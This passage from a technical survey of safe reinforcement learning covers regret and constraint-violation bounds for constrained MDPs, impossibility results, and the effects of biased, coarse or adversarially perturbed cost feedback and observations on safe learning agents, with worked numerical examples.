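| S-OPS, newer analysis | Baseline and a bound on its cost | Yes | √T/d | 100,000 |
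| MA-OPS | Baseline and a bound on its cost | Yes | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 2,750 |
| CV-OPS | Only that some policy is strictly safe | Yes | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 6,300 |

In the last row, an agent with no baseline gets a better bound than S-OPS gets with one. This is because CV-OPS can search for a large margin without having to stay safe, while S-OPS is limited to the small margin it was given. Before MA-OPS, an engineer with a poor baseline therefore had to choose between slow learning and some early violations. The table also leaves out how the bounds depend on the size of the task. When d and ρ are about equal and the rewards come from a fixed distribution, DOPE+ has the better leading term, by a factor of √H.

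### What "every episode" covers

Stradi and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. This expectation also averages over the coin toss in S-OPS, so the definition does not require the policy that the toss selects to meet the limit.

Consider the warehouse robot with a limit of two collisions per shift, and let a shift have 200 steps. Suppose the baseline causes no collisions. In the first shift, the pessimistic cost of any other policy is 200, and the mixing rule gives

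1 − λ = (2 − 0) / (200 − 0) = 0.01.

With a probability of 1%, the robot follows an untested policy for the entire shift. If it then collides at every step, that shift has 200 collisions, but the theorem still holds because the expected number of collisions per shift is exactly two.

OptPess-LP and DOPE never run a whole episode with a policy that has failed the pessimistic test, and at first they run only the baseline. This is an advantage if the main worry is an untested controller running unsupervised. But a policy that passes the test can still choose actions at random. For example, it might have a 1% chance of driving into an unexplored aisle on the first step and staying there for the rest of the shift, again leaving an untested controller running unsupervised.

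A limit on the expected cost gives some protection to a single run. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that a run's cost is at least k times the limit is at most 1/k. In the robot example above, at most one shift in ten can have 20 or more collisions, and at most one in a hundred can have 200 or more. The robot reaches the second bound exactly, so no stronger general bound is possible.

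The limit also applies to each episode separately, so the total number of disasters it permits grows with the length of training. Suppose a designer uses α to cap the probability of a disaster in any episode at 0.001. An algorithm that respects this limit in each of 100,000 episodes may still cause 100 disasters on average. To allow an average of only one disaster over all of training, the designer would need a limit of 0.00001. The baseline would have to be safer than even that limit, and the regret bounds contain the inverse of the margin between the two.

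The guarantee for every episode also depends on the confidence bounds. OptPess-LP and MA-OPS meet the limit throughout training with probability at least 1 − δ, and DOPE and S-OPS with probability at least 1 − 5δ. An engineer who wants 99% confidence from S-OPS can set δ to 0.002 instead of 0.01, which widens the cost intervals by only about 5% in the example with 100,000 episodes. The regret bounds hold with a slightly lower probability, 1 − 11δ in the original analysis of S-OPS.

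### Limits on each step

Some requirements should limit each step rather than the average over an episode. For example, a car should not speed near a school, even if it kept to the speed limit for most of the journey.

Li and colleagues offer a weaker form of this, in which each limit applies to the expected cost at one step, averaged over everything that might happen at that step. Their algorithm uses the same mixing rule to meet these limits in every episode, with high probability. Suppose the limit on expected collisions at step 7 is 0.1. A robot that reaches the loading bay at step 7 in one run out of ten, and always hits something there, still meets the limit.

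A stricter form limits the cost of every action the agent takes, in every state. This rules out the coin toss, because with a limit of 0.5 on the mean cost of each action, the agent may never take an action with a mean cost of 0.9. In the original two-action task, it would have to take the cautious action forever and earn nothing. It also could not find out that the new action, with a mean cost of 0.4, is allowed, because it could not try that action while a cost of 1 was still possible.

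To make progress, such an agent has to infer the cost of untried actions from similar ones. Suppose the action is a speed v between 0 and 1, and the agent knows that the mean cost rises linearly from 0.1 at v = 0 to an unknown value of at most 1 at v = 1. The slope is then at most 0.9, so any speed up to 0.44 is certain to keep the mean cost within the limit of 0.5. If the true mean cost is 0.1 + 0.8v, and the agent measures it at v = 0.44 to within 0.02, it can conclude that speeds up to 0.47 are also safe. By repeating this process, it can approach the true maximum safe speed of 0.5 without ever exceeding the limit on the mean cost.

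Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, study limits on each step in a linear MDP, where the agent can generalise between actions through a set of known features. They prove zero violation throughout learning, with high probability, and regret of order

(1 + 1/κ) √( log(1/κ) n³H⁴T ),

where n is the number of features and κ the safety threshold. The number of states does not appear, so the result can apply to much larger tasks than those for S-OPS or DOPE.

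Roknilamouki and colleagues focus mainly on the shape of the set of available actions. In the example with speeds, the agent can move from standstill to any other speed through all the values in between. This makes the set *star-convex*, meaning that straight lines from some central point to every other point stay inside the set. In collision avoidance, the set is often not star-convex. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the actions in between would steer it into the obstacle. Their regret bound covers both kinds of set, and their proof for star-convex sets also corrects an error in earlier work.

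## Lower bounds and impossibility results

MA-OPS has regret of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), and no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. The second claim is a *lower bound*, a result that holds for every possible algorithm, and most of the lower bounds below rest on the same argument.

### Two worlds that look alike

Suppose that the limit is 0.50 and a new action has a mean cost of 0.50 in one world and 0.51 in another. Always taking the action is safe in the first world and unsafe in the second. The agent is not told which world it is in and observes only a cost of 0 or 1 on each trial.

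After 10,000 trials, the average cost has a standard error of 0.005, so the two possible means, 0.50 and 0.51, lie two standard errors apart. The best test guesses 0.51 if the average exceeds 0.505 and 0.50 otherwise, and it is wrong about 16% of the time whichever mean is true. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 54,000 trials. An agent that uses 99% Hoeffding confidence intervals needs about 106,000 trials before the intervals around the two means stop overlapping.

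An agent's choices depend only on its observations and its own random draws, so if two worlds produce nearly the same observations, the agent must behave nearly the same in both. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the worlds by at most √(K/2), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observations in the two worlds. K grows in proportion to the number of trials. If the mean feedback is 0.50 in one world and 0.51 in the other, K is about 0.0002 per trial, so after 1,000 trials the probability of any event differs by at most 0.32.

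Noisy feedback makes it hard to distinguish an environment where an action violates the safety constraint from one where the action is allowed. An agent that avoids the action often enough in the first environment will avoid it almost as often in the second, where doing so loses reward unnecessarily. A lower bound adds up this lost reward.

### Why the agent needs a baseline

Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) proved in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* that if an algorithm meets the safety limit in every round with high probability, its regret in general grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They studied tree-form decision problems, such as games against an opponent whose habits the agent can exploit. Stradi and colleagues point out that the result holds even for bandit problems, which have one state and one step.

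Two small examples illustrate the difficulty. In the first, one of two actions has a safety cost of 0.2 and the other 0.9, the limit on expected cost is 0.5, and the agent does not know which action is which. It has no data before its first episode, so it takes action A with the same probability x in both cases. Staying within the limit requires x to be at least 0.57 if A has the lower cost and at most 0.43 if A has the higher cost. No x satisfies both conditions, so the first episode is unsafe in at least one case.

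In the other example, the agent does know a safe policy, but one whose cost is exactly at the limit of 0.5. A new action earns 1 more per episode and has a cost of either 0.1 or 0.9. If the cost is 0.9, taking the action with any positive probability breaks the limit, so an agent that is safe with 99% probability must have at least a 99% chance of never trying it. Until it tries the action, the agent can't tell the two cases apart. So even if the cost is 0.1, there is at least a 99% chance that the agent never tries the action and loses 1 unit of reward in every episode of training.

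The obstacle disappears if the agent knows a baseline strategy that stays strictly below the limit, even by a small margin, because it can then mix the untried action with the baseline at a low, safe rate. Bernasconi and colleagues showed that regret can grow sublinearly in this case. For agents without such a strategy, they relaxed the requirement so that the total violation need only grow sublinearly.

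### An excess too small to detect

A known baseline makes learning possible, but safety still increases the agent's regret. Stradi and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret for any algorithm whose constraint violation grows more slowly than √T, a class far broader than the algorithms that are safe in every episode.

Their task has one state, two actions and a limit of 0.5. The cautious action earns nothing and costs 0.5 − ρ. The tempting action earns 0.5 and costs exactly 0.5 in one world and 0.5 + ε in the other, where ε is of order 1/√T. If the agent takes the cautious action with probability q in the costlier world, its expected cost is

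0.5 + ε − (ε + ρ)q,

so it stays within the limit only if q is at least ε/(ε + ρ). Over T episodes, an agent with total violation V must take the cautious action at least (εT − V)/(ε + ρ) times on average. Since εT is of order √T, a violation that grows more slowly than √T hardly reduces this number. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart within T episodes, so it is likely to take the cautious action about as often when the tempting one is allowed, and it then loses 0.5 each time. Its regret is at least about εT/(2ρ), which is of order √T/ρ. The argument uses only the sum of the excess costs, so it also applies to algorithms with a small signed violation.

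Zuo and Stradi repeat the proof with ε = 1/(8√T). For 10,000 episodes and ρ = 0.1, ε is 0.00125. The agent must take the cautious action in at least 1.2% of episodes, which costs it about 62 units of reward in the world where that was unnecessary. After some rounding down, the proven bound is √T/(32ρ), or 31 units, with a probability of almost 3/4. (The original proof by Stradi and colleagues takes the divergence to be ε² per trial, when it is about 2ε². Correcting this lowers their stated probability from 3/4 to about 0.65 and leaves the rate unchanged.)

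Choosing an excess ε of order 1/√T makes the agent's total loss greatest. With a larger ε, the agent must be more cautious, losing on the order of ε/ρ per episode, but it finds out whether the caution was needed after on the order of 1/ε² episodes, so its total loss is of order 1/(ερ). With a smaller ε, the run ends before the agent finds out, and the total loss is of order εT/ρ. The first total shrinks as ε grows and the second increases, so the loss peaks where they are equal, at ε = 1/√T.

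The √T/ρ term is thus the reward the agent gives up to guard against an excess cost too small to detect from its data. The factor 1/ρ arises because, in this task, lowering the expected cost by one unit means giving up 0.5/ρ units of reward. This rate is also roughly the optimal Lagrange multiplier in the higher-cost world.

An agent whose violation may grow like √T can avoid the extra regret by always taking the tempting action. Even in the world where that action has the higher cost, its total excess is only εT, or 12.5 in the example with 10,000 episodes. This is why OptCMDP, whose positive violation is of order √T, can have a regret bound without 1/ρ.

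Over a million episodes with ρ = 0.1, the proven loss is only about 310 units, while the best policy earns 500,000. The bound shows that no algorithm can remove the factor √T/ρ, but it doesn't imply that safe learning must be slow in practice.

### The price of a poor baseline

For agents that must be safe in every episode, Zuo and Stradi added the term 1/(dρ). Their task has three actions and a cost limit of 0.5. The baseline action has reward 0 and cost 0.5 − d. The other two actions both have reward 1, but one has cost 0.5 − ρ and the other has cost 0.5 + 2ρ. The task has two versions, which differ only in which of these two actions has the lower cost. In either version, an agent that knew which of the two was safe could earn the full reward safely from the first episode.

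With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the baseline costs 0.49, the good action 0.4 and the bad one 0.7. Until the agent has enough evidence, its policy must be safe in both worlds. Averaged over the two worlds, each new action costs 0.55, which is 0.05 above the limit, while the baseline is 0.01 below it. The agent can therefore give the two new actions a combined probability of at most 1/6. In general, this maximum is 2d/(ρ + 2d).

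Individual costs are still 0 or 1, so one trial is not enough to identify the good action. An efficient sequential test with a 1% error rate takes about 24 trials on average. With one trial every six episodes, the test takes about 140 episodes, during which the agent loses about 120 units of reward. The number of trials grows like 1/ρ² as ρ shrinks, and the number of episodes per trial is of order ρ/d, so the total number of episodes is of order 1/(dρ).

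The agent could try to shorten the search by risking an unsafe policy early. The proof rules this out in four steps:

1. Take the first n episodes, where n is about 1/(768dρ), and follow the agent until it first picks a policy that is unsafe in either world.
2. Until then, the new actions have a combined probability of at most 2d/ρ per episode, and each trial adds at most 48ρ² to the divergence. The total stays below 1/8, so by Pinsker's inequality no event differs in probability by more than 1/4 between the worlds.
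3. Suppose the agent is in world 1. It picks a policy that is unsafe there with probability at most δ, because the algorithm is safe. In world 2 it would pick a policy unsafe for world 2 with probability at most δ, so in world 1 it does so with probability at most δ + 1/4.
4. With probability at least 3/4 − 2δ, the agent therefore uses only policies that are safe in both worlds for all n episodes, and loses at least two thirds of a unit in each.

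This gives a regret of at least 1/(1152dρ). In the example, this bound is less than one unit, far below the 120 estimated above, so the theorem is useful for understanding how the loss scales with the margins but not for estimating its size.

The 1/(dρ) term comes from finding a better policy when the baseline leaves little room to experiment. It stays fixed as the number of episodes T increases, while the term of order √T/ρ keeps growing. Up to constants, the two are equal after 1/d² episodes, or 10,000 for a baseline margin d of 0.01. Zuo and Stradi's theorem combines them into a single lower bound that holds when d ≤ ρ ≤ 1/8 and T is at least 1/(dρ).

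### Earlier bounds for bandits

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, had already studied bandits that must keep their expected cost within a limit in every round. Their algorithm, OPB, has regret of order √T/d, and their lower bound is of order max{√T, 1/d²}.

The two problems in each pair used in the proof differ in whether one action's cost is within the limit. That action earns 4Δ, where Δ is a small unit of reward, and its cost is either c below the limit or 2c above it. If its cost is below the limit, the best policy always takes it. If its cost is above the limit, the best safe policy mixes two other actions, taking one with a cost c below the limit two thirds of the time and one with a cost 2c above it the rest of the time, for an average reward of 10Δ/3. An agent that uses this mixture when the first action is within the limit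 earns 2Δ/3 less per round than the best policy.

*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) extends the analysis and gives a lower bound containing a term of order (1 − r)/d², where r is the baseline's mean reward. The factor 1 − r makes sense because an agent that must keep using its baseline loses little if the baseline already earns almost the maximum reward.

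As Zuo and Stradi point out, the 1/d² term comes from problems in which the baseline is also the safest policy, so their safety margins, d and ρ, are equal and 1/d² equals 1/(dρ). Their own bound treats the two margins separately. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, 1/(dρ) is 1,000 and 1/d² is 10,000, so the existence of a much safer policy shortens the search even though the agent has to find that policy first.

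The new bound also narrows the gap between upper and lower bounds for tasks with fixed rewards. Its √T/ρ term applies to these tasks because both of Zuo and Stradi's constructions keep the rewards constant. When the baseline is the safest policy, the √T/d + 1/d² regret bounds of OptPess-LP and DOPE+ therefore have the best possible dependence on T and the margin, up to logarithmic factors.

### Costs that change

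The results so far assume that mean costs stay fixed during training. If they can change unpredictably, past measurements guarantee nothing about the next episode, and avoiding all violations means giving up a lot of reward. In the earlier example with a baseline cost of 0.1, S-OPS could take the new action every time once it had measured the action's cost at 0.4. If that cost might jump to 1 in the next episode, the agent can never take the action with probability above 4/9, however long the cost has stayed at 0.4. If the cost never rises, the agent still loses 0.44 in reward every episode. S-OPS and MA-OPS avoid this loss by assuming that costs come from a fixed distribution.

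An agent that may sometimes break the limit has more freedom, but the regret it can achieve depends on the policy it is compared with. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) compares it with the best fixed policy whose average cost over the whole run is within the limit. The paper shows that no algorithm can always match that policy's reward if an adversary chooses the rewards and costs.

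An example with no noise at all shows why. In each episode a machine can run or rest. Resting earns and costs nothing, and the limit is 0.5. In the first half of training, running earns 0.5 and costs 1. In the second half, one of two things happens:

- Running becomes free, while still earning 0.5. Its average cost over the whole run is then 0.5, so the comparison policy always runs the machine and earns 0.5T.
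- Running becomes lucrative, earning 1 while still costing 1. The comparison policy then runs the machine half the time and earns 0.375T.

To avoid a shortfall if running becomes free, the agent has to run the machine throughout the first half. But this uses up the entire cost allowance of T/2, so if running becomes highly rewarding instead, the agent has to leave the machine idle when running it would bring the most reward. If the agent runs it in a fraction y of the first-half episodes, its shortfall is 0.25(1 − y)T in the free case and at least (0.25y − 0.125)T in the high-reward case. The best compromise is y = 0.75, where both expressions give a regret of T/16. More data would not help, since the agent already sees every reward and cost exactly. Letting low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones would not help either, because the calculation already allows this.

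*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) avoids the impossibility by requiring the comparison policy to meet the limit in *every* episode. In the example, such a policy can run the machine only half the time, because running costs 1 throughout the first half. An agent that does the same matches it in both cases, with no violation. Under this comparison, the paper proves the same guarantees as it does for costs from a fixed distribution.

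This also explains how Roy and Das can obtain order √T for both regret and positive violation with adversarial rewards and costs, even without a Slater margin or a known baseline. Their bounds can hold only against a comparison policy more restricted than one that meets the limit on average. In the example, keeping positive violation to order √T would require the agent to rest the machine in about half of the episodes in the first half. If running had zero cost in the second half, the agent's regret against a policy that meets the limit only on average would be about T/8. Roy and Das translate the task into constrained online convex optimisation, where researchers usually compare the learner with a fixed decision that satisfies the constraint in every round. Zhu and colleagues likewise compare OMDPD with a policy that is safe in every episode.

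The restriction makes low regret easier to achieve and less impressive. If running the machine has a safety cost of 0 in 9,999 episodes and 1 in the other one, a fixed policy that is safe in every episode can run it only half the time. An agent that rests the machine in half of all episodes therefore has no regret. A policy that only has to meet the limit on average could run the machine every time and collect twice the reward.

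*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), a paper on bandits, places a similar requirement on the task itself. When the agent sees only the costs of the actions it takes, the paper assumes that some action stays strictly below the limit in every round. It defines ρ by that action's worst round, so one bad round can make ρ very small for the entire run.

Zuo and Stradi mention two other ways around the 2009 result. One assumes that costs change only slowly. The other keeps the more demanding comparison policy but guarantees only a fixed share of its reward. In the machine example, an agent that runs the machine in five sevenths of the first-half episodes is guaranteed six sevenths of the comparison policy's reward, whichever case follows.

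### Noise and the worst case

A lower bound means that every algorithm does badly on some task, though that task may be unlike the one an engineer has. It helps to ask how each result would change if cost readings were exact, or if the task were easier than the one in the proof.

| Result | With exact cost readings | In an easier task |
|---|---|---|
| No safe learning without a baseline | Still holds | The agent may be lucky, but cannot know it in advance |
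| Regret of order √T/ρ | Disappears after one trial of the tempting action | Smaller if the best policy stays well below the limit |
| Added regret of order 1/(dρ) | Falls to order ρ/d | Smaller if the baseline already earns nearly the full reward |
| Linear regret against a policy that is safe only on average, with changing costs | Still holds | Disappears if costs come from a fixed distribution |

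The √T/ρ term depends most on noise. In the 1/(dρ) term, the effects of noise and caution multiply. With exact readings, the agent with three actions would need one trial instead of 24, and about 6 episodes instead of 140. The remaining wait is due entirely to the baseline's thin margin.

The proof of the √T/ρ bound uses two worlds in which the cost of the tempting action differs from the limit by less than the agent can measure. In real tasks, the best safe policy often uses up the whole limit, so small errors in the estimated cost matter in any run. In the original two-action task, suppose the agent knows the cautious action's cost and has tried the risky one 10,000 times. It must still allow for the risky action costing 0.916 instead of 0.9, so it takes that action 49% of the time instead of 50%. It loses only 0.01 per episode, but the loss never quite reaches zero. Zuo and Stradi note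 that Amani and colleagues (2019) obtained sharper regret bounds for a related bandit problem where the best action has a known margin below the limit.

Training in a simulator removes the need for a baseline but still requires samples. According to Zuo and Stradi, existing bounds on the number of samples needed to produce an exactly safe policy grow as 1/ρ², even when the agent can explore without restriction.

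## Cost feedback that is biased, coarse or corrupted

The algorithms in the earlier sections assume that cost readings are correct on average, so noise slows learning but does not permanently mislead the agent. Real detectors often err in one direction. For example, a warehouse robot's bumper sensor may miss a light collision, but it will rarely register one that never happened.

In the two-action task, a policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.5625 has an expected cost of 0.55, against a limit of 0.5. Suppose each run costs either 0 or 1 and the detector misses a fifth of the harms. The readings then have a mean of 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, and the 99% Hoeffding interval narrows around 0.44 as the number of runs grows. The table assumes an average reading of exactly 0.44.

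| Runs | Interval | Contains the true cost, 0.55 | Contains the limit, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 to 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | 0.37 to 0.51 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.39 to 0.49 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 0.42 to 0.46 | No | No |

After about 740 runs the agent is 99% sure that an unsafe policy is safe, and more data only make it surer.

The agent also will not stay at this policy. The two actions have reported costs of 0.72 and 0.08, so the policy that looks best takes the risky action with probability 0.656. Its readings average 0.5, but its true cost is 0.625. Once the agent settles on it, every episode is 0.125 over the limit and the positive violation grows in proportion to T, regardless of the algorithm's theoretical bound. In general, a detector that misses a share q of all harms raises the effective limit from α to α/(1 − q).

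Pessimism only delays this. In this example, a pessimistic agent's policy is truly safe until the confidence width falls below 0.1, which happens after about 265 trials of each action. So the agent becomes unsafe as it learns, the reverse of the usual pattern.

### Which errors average out

If a sensor's random errors have a mean of zero whatever the true cost, the average reading still approaches the true mean cost as samples accumulate. For example, if true costs lie between 0 and 1 and readings are off by up to 0.5 in either direction, the readings range from −0.5 to 1.5. This doubles the width of the Hoeffding confidence interval, so the agent needs four times as many samples for the same precision.

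A detector that reports only "harm" or "no harm" cannot err in this way, because a wrong reading is always too high for a harmless run and too low for a harmful one. If it gets one run in five wrong, in both directions alike, a true mean of c becomes

0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.6c.

The reported cost equals the true cost c only at 0.5, so the error does not change the best policy in the two-action task, where the limit is also 0.5. With a limit of 0.7, the agent would settle at a true cost of 0.83, and with a limit of 0.3, it would settle at 0.17. If the limit caps the probability of a disaster at 0.001, even a policy that never causes one has a reported rate of 0.2, so every policy appears to violate the limit.

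### Limits observed with noise

Sometimes the limit itself is uncertain. A self-driving car may enter an area with unfamiliar traffic rules, and doctors who test a new drug do not yet know the safe dose. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, model this by letting the agent observe a noisy sample of the limit at every step, along with the reward and the cost. Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the samples from the most recent γt episodes, where t is the current episode and γ is a fixed share between 0 and 1. The estimate has a confidence width of

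H √( 4 ln(mSAHT/δ) / N ),

where N counts the visits to the state and action within that window. SPOT then applies the updates of OptPrimalDual-CMDP, with either a pessimistic limit (the estimate minus the width) or an optimistic one (the estimate plus the width).

Regret and signed violation are of order √T in both versions, the same rate as with a known limit. For the task with 100 states and 4 actions, and with γ = 1, pessimism about the limit makes one term of the regret bound about 20 times as large. Zuo and He say that pessimism reduces violation in return, but their bounds hardly show this. With a single limit, the terms that differ between the two violation bounds are about 5% smaller for the pessimistic version, and with four limits they are larger. These are upper bounds, so the pessimistic version may still be safer in practice.

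The guarantee covers only limits whose samples are right on average. It also compares the estimate with a fixed mean, although Zuo and He want the method to cope with limits that change. Suppose the mean limit falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after episode 10,000 and the window covers half of all episodes so far. In episode 12,000, two thirds of the window predates the change, so the estimate is still about 0.47. The window contains old samples until episode 20,000.

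### Safe or unsafe labels

People often find it easier to call an action safe or unsafe than to put a number on its cost. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) studies an agent that gets only such labels and must never take an unsafe action, even during training. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot must not roll down the stairs. Between episodes, the robot can ask its owner about any action in any state it has seen, including actions it has not tried. The owner's answers replace the dangerous trials that an agent with bandit feedback would need.

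Their algorithm, SABRE, keeps track of every rule for telling safe from unsafe that fits the labels so far. It works in cycles:

1. Find the policies that are safe under all the remaining rules. One of these is a policy known from the start to be safe, such as standing still.
2. Among them, use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find one that often visits states where the remaining rules disagree.
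3. Run it for a batch of episodes and request labels for the disputed actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then return to step 1 with the larger set of safe policies.

Roughly speaking, after h cycles, the agent knows whether the first h actions of any safe policy are safe. After H cycles, SABRE maximises the real reward within the final set.

A robot learning how close it can safely come to the stairs needs few labels. Suppose it finds itself at random distances from the edge, and moving forward is safe only beyond some unknown distance. It has to ask for a label only when its distance lies between the largest one labelled unsafe and the smallest one labelled safe. That gap shrinks quickly, so the robot asks for only about 19 labels on average in 10,000 visits. In the general theorem, the number of episodes grows at least like H⁴/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward,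 but the number of labels grows only like AH² log(1/ε).

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated task with 21 underlying states, 4 actions and 5 steps, using five runs of 7,000 episodes. SABRE took no unsafe actions and requested labels for about 0.2% of the states and actions it encountered. An agent trained on the reward alone reached a similar final reward but took many unsafe actions during training. The test satisfied the theorem's assumptions about labels and rules, so it shows that the method works as designed but gives little evidence of how often those assumptions hold.

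Safety labels carry less information than numerical costs. In the earlier speed example, measuring the mean cost at 0.44 showed that 0.47 was safe, but a label of "safe" at 0.44 does not show whether 0.45 is safe. Bennett and colleagues point out that labels have this disadvantage even when they are exact and the numerical readings are noisy.

SABRE's safety guarantee holds with certainty, but only if every label is correct and the list of candidate rules includes the true one. Suppose the robot must stay 30 centimetres from the stairs and the owner mistakenly labels 20 centimetres as safe. SABRE discards every rule that requires more than 20 centimetres, including the true one. From the next batch on, it queries the owner only about states on which the remaining rules disagree, which saves the owner's time but means that no later answer can reveal the mistake. An owner who gets 1% of labels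 wrong has a 17% chance of making at least one error in 19 answers.

*TraCeS* (2025) uses even coarser labels, marking each whole run as safe or unsafe, and learns how much each step contributed to the violation. These labels don't record how severe a violation was, which matters when the limit is on expected cost. If a policy causes 1,000 collisions in one shift out of 100 and none in the others, its expected cost is 10, five times the robot's limit of two, but only 1% of its shifts are labeled unsafe.

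Judgements about which of two runs was worse have a similar weakness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) examines the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn such comparisons into scores. When a few runs have very high costs, the model can infer a symmetric cost distribution whose mean is too low, making an unsafe policy appear safe. The paper adds a "dead zone" to the model to encourage cost distributions with a long tail.

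### Perturbed observations

An agent can also cause harm because it misperceives the state. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to run fast between two boundaries, or in a circle, without exceeding a speed limit or leaving a safe area. They then changed each number in the robots' observations by at most 0.05, or 0.025 for some robots, while leaving the true state, rewards and costs unchanged.

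One of the two main attacks picks the false observation that leads to the highest expected cost, and the other picks the one that leads to the highest expected reward. The second attack also makes the robot unsafe, because the best safe policy already gets the most reward that any safe policy can, and the robot can only get more by being unsafe. This attack is harder to notice because performance does not drop.

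The next table gives averages over five training runs with 50 test episodes each. All policies come from the same Lagrange multiplier method. The "Standard" policies were trained without perturbations, and the others were trained under random perturbations or the cost-maximising attack.

| Task | Training | Reward without attack | Cost without attack | Cost under cost attack | Cost under reward attack |
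|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | Standard | 561 | 0.16 | 184 | 184 |
| | Random perturbations | 557 | 0 | 184 | 184 |
| | Cost attack | 506 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Ant, running | Standard | 703 | 1.3 | 66 | 121 |
| | Random perturbations | 698 | 1.3 | 55 | 81 |
| | Cost attack | 615 | 0 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car, circling | Standard | 447 | 1.3 | 39 | 89 |
| | Random perturbations | 430 | 0.1 | 71 | 95 |
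| | Cost attack | 270 | 0 | 1.4 | 9.0 |

Training with random perturbations gave the cars no useful protection against targeted ones. Training under attack greatly reduced the costs but lowered the running car's reward by 10% and the circling car's by 40%.

In theory, a policy that meets the limit under the cost-maximising attack meets it under every perturbation of the same size. But the circling car trained against that attack had a cost of 1.4 under it and 9.0 under the reward-maximising attack. The computed attack was therefore not the true worst case, because it relied on learned estimates of future cost. A theorem in the paper bounds the cost under any attack, but the bound is loose for long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a perturbation of 0.05 and a policy of moderate sensitivity (a Lipschitz constant of 1), it allows an excess of over 20,000,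 although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

The attacks also require access to the policy and to estimates of its future rewards and costs, whereas ordinary sensor faults are not guided by this information. An attack adapted from ordinary reinforcement learning, which tries to change the robot's actions as much as possible in risky states, raised the running car's cost only to 3.7. The figure of 184 therefore reflects the effect of a deliberate attack better than that of an ordinary sensor fault, such as a dirty lens.

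Training under attack worked because the agent still received correct costs and could learn which reactions to false observations did harm. If an attacker corrupts the cost readings instead, the agent loses the information it needs to learn this. An attacker can make a policy with a true cost of 0.55 appear to meet the limit of 0.5 by changing only one reading in 20 from 1 to 0.

### Underestimates that the learner creates

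A learner can underestimate costs even with a perfect detector. Suppose a robot must keep its cost below 0.5 and compares 100 routes, each with a true cost of 0.55. If its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16 of them fall below the limit. The robot picks its route from those 16, so it underestimates the cost of the route it takes, even though its errors average out over all 100.

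These errors accumulate when the learner computes long-run costs from its own estimates. A standard method estimates the cost of an action as the immediate cost plus the estimated cost from the next state onwards. While the policy is over the limit, the method may use the lowest estimate among the actions available in that next state. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.5, and each estimate is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.4 three times in four and 0.6 otherwise, so it averages 0.45, which is 0.05 too low. Over a task with 20 steps, 19 such choices can make the estimated total nearly 1 lower than the true total of 10.

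Random errors can cause trouble whenever an algorithm does more than average them. *Zeroth-Order Constrained Optimization from a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2025) shows this for constrained optimisation in general. It examines a method that uses the slopes of the constraints to steer each update back towards the limits. When noisy estimates replace the true slopes, terms that should cancel no longer do, and the method loses its guarantee of meeting the constraints, even though the estimates are nearly right on average. The paper restores the guarantee, up to a small error, by directly measuring how the constraints change in the few directions that the update uses.

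Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the bias in neural network agents. They tested two common methods: CPO, which keeps each policy update small, and PID Lagrangian, which smooths changes in the multiplier. They compared the learned cost estimates with the policy's actual discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training across several simulated tasks. An agent with such estimates mistakes rewarding but unsafe actions for safe ones, and the error then spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

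Their correction, MICE, makes the agent more wary of places where it has recently done harm:

1. It stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost.
2. It compares each new state with the ten nearest stored ones and computes an extra cost b = √( Σ ξ/(ℓ² + ξ) ), where ℓ is the distance to a stored state and ξ is 0.001. Before rescaling, b is about 3.2 if all ten distances are zero and 0.95 if they are all 0.1.
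3. It adds βb to the observed cost when it updates the long-run estimate.
4. It compares the estimate with the costs recorded in recent runs, and raises β if the estimate was too low or lowers β if it was too high.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit, using a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six random seeds. On the speed tasks, MICE's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. On the navigation tasks, it exceeded the limit much less than the comparison methods did, at similar or better reward. They show the violations as learning curves without totals, so the improvement is hard to quantify exactly. The bias in MICE's cost estimates also shrank towards zero.

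A further test showed that it matters which states receive the extra cost. Replacing it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 in every state lowered the agent's reward, and the agent broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. Another common remedy, training two cost networks and using the higher estimate, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The experiments are better evidence for MICE than its theorems. The convergence proof assumes a finite task with a separate table entry for every state and action. It also makes the correction fade, because the formula for β includes a factor γⁿ at the nth update, where γ is now the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.0066 at update 500, whether or not the bias has gone. The bound on the violation after an update is lower than CPO's by the expected total of the extra costs. But with the settings in the experiments, it still contains a term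 of about 1,400 times the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, compared with a limit of 25.

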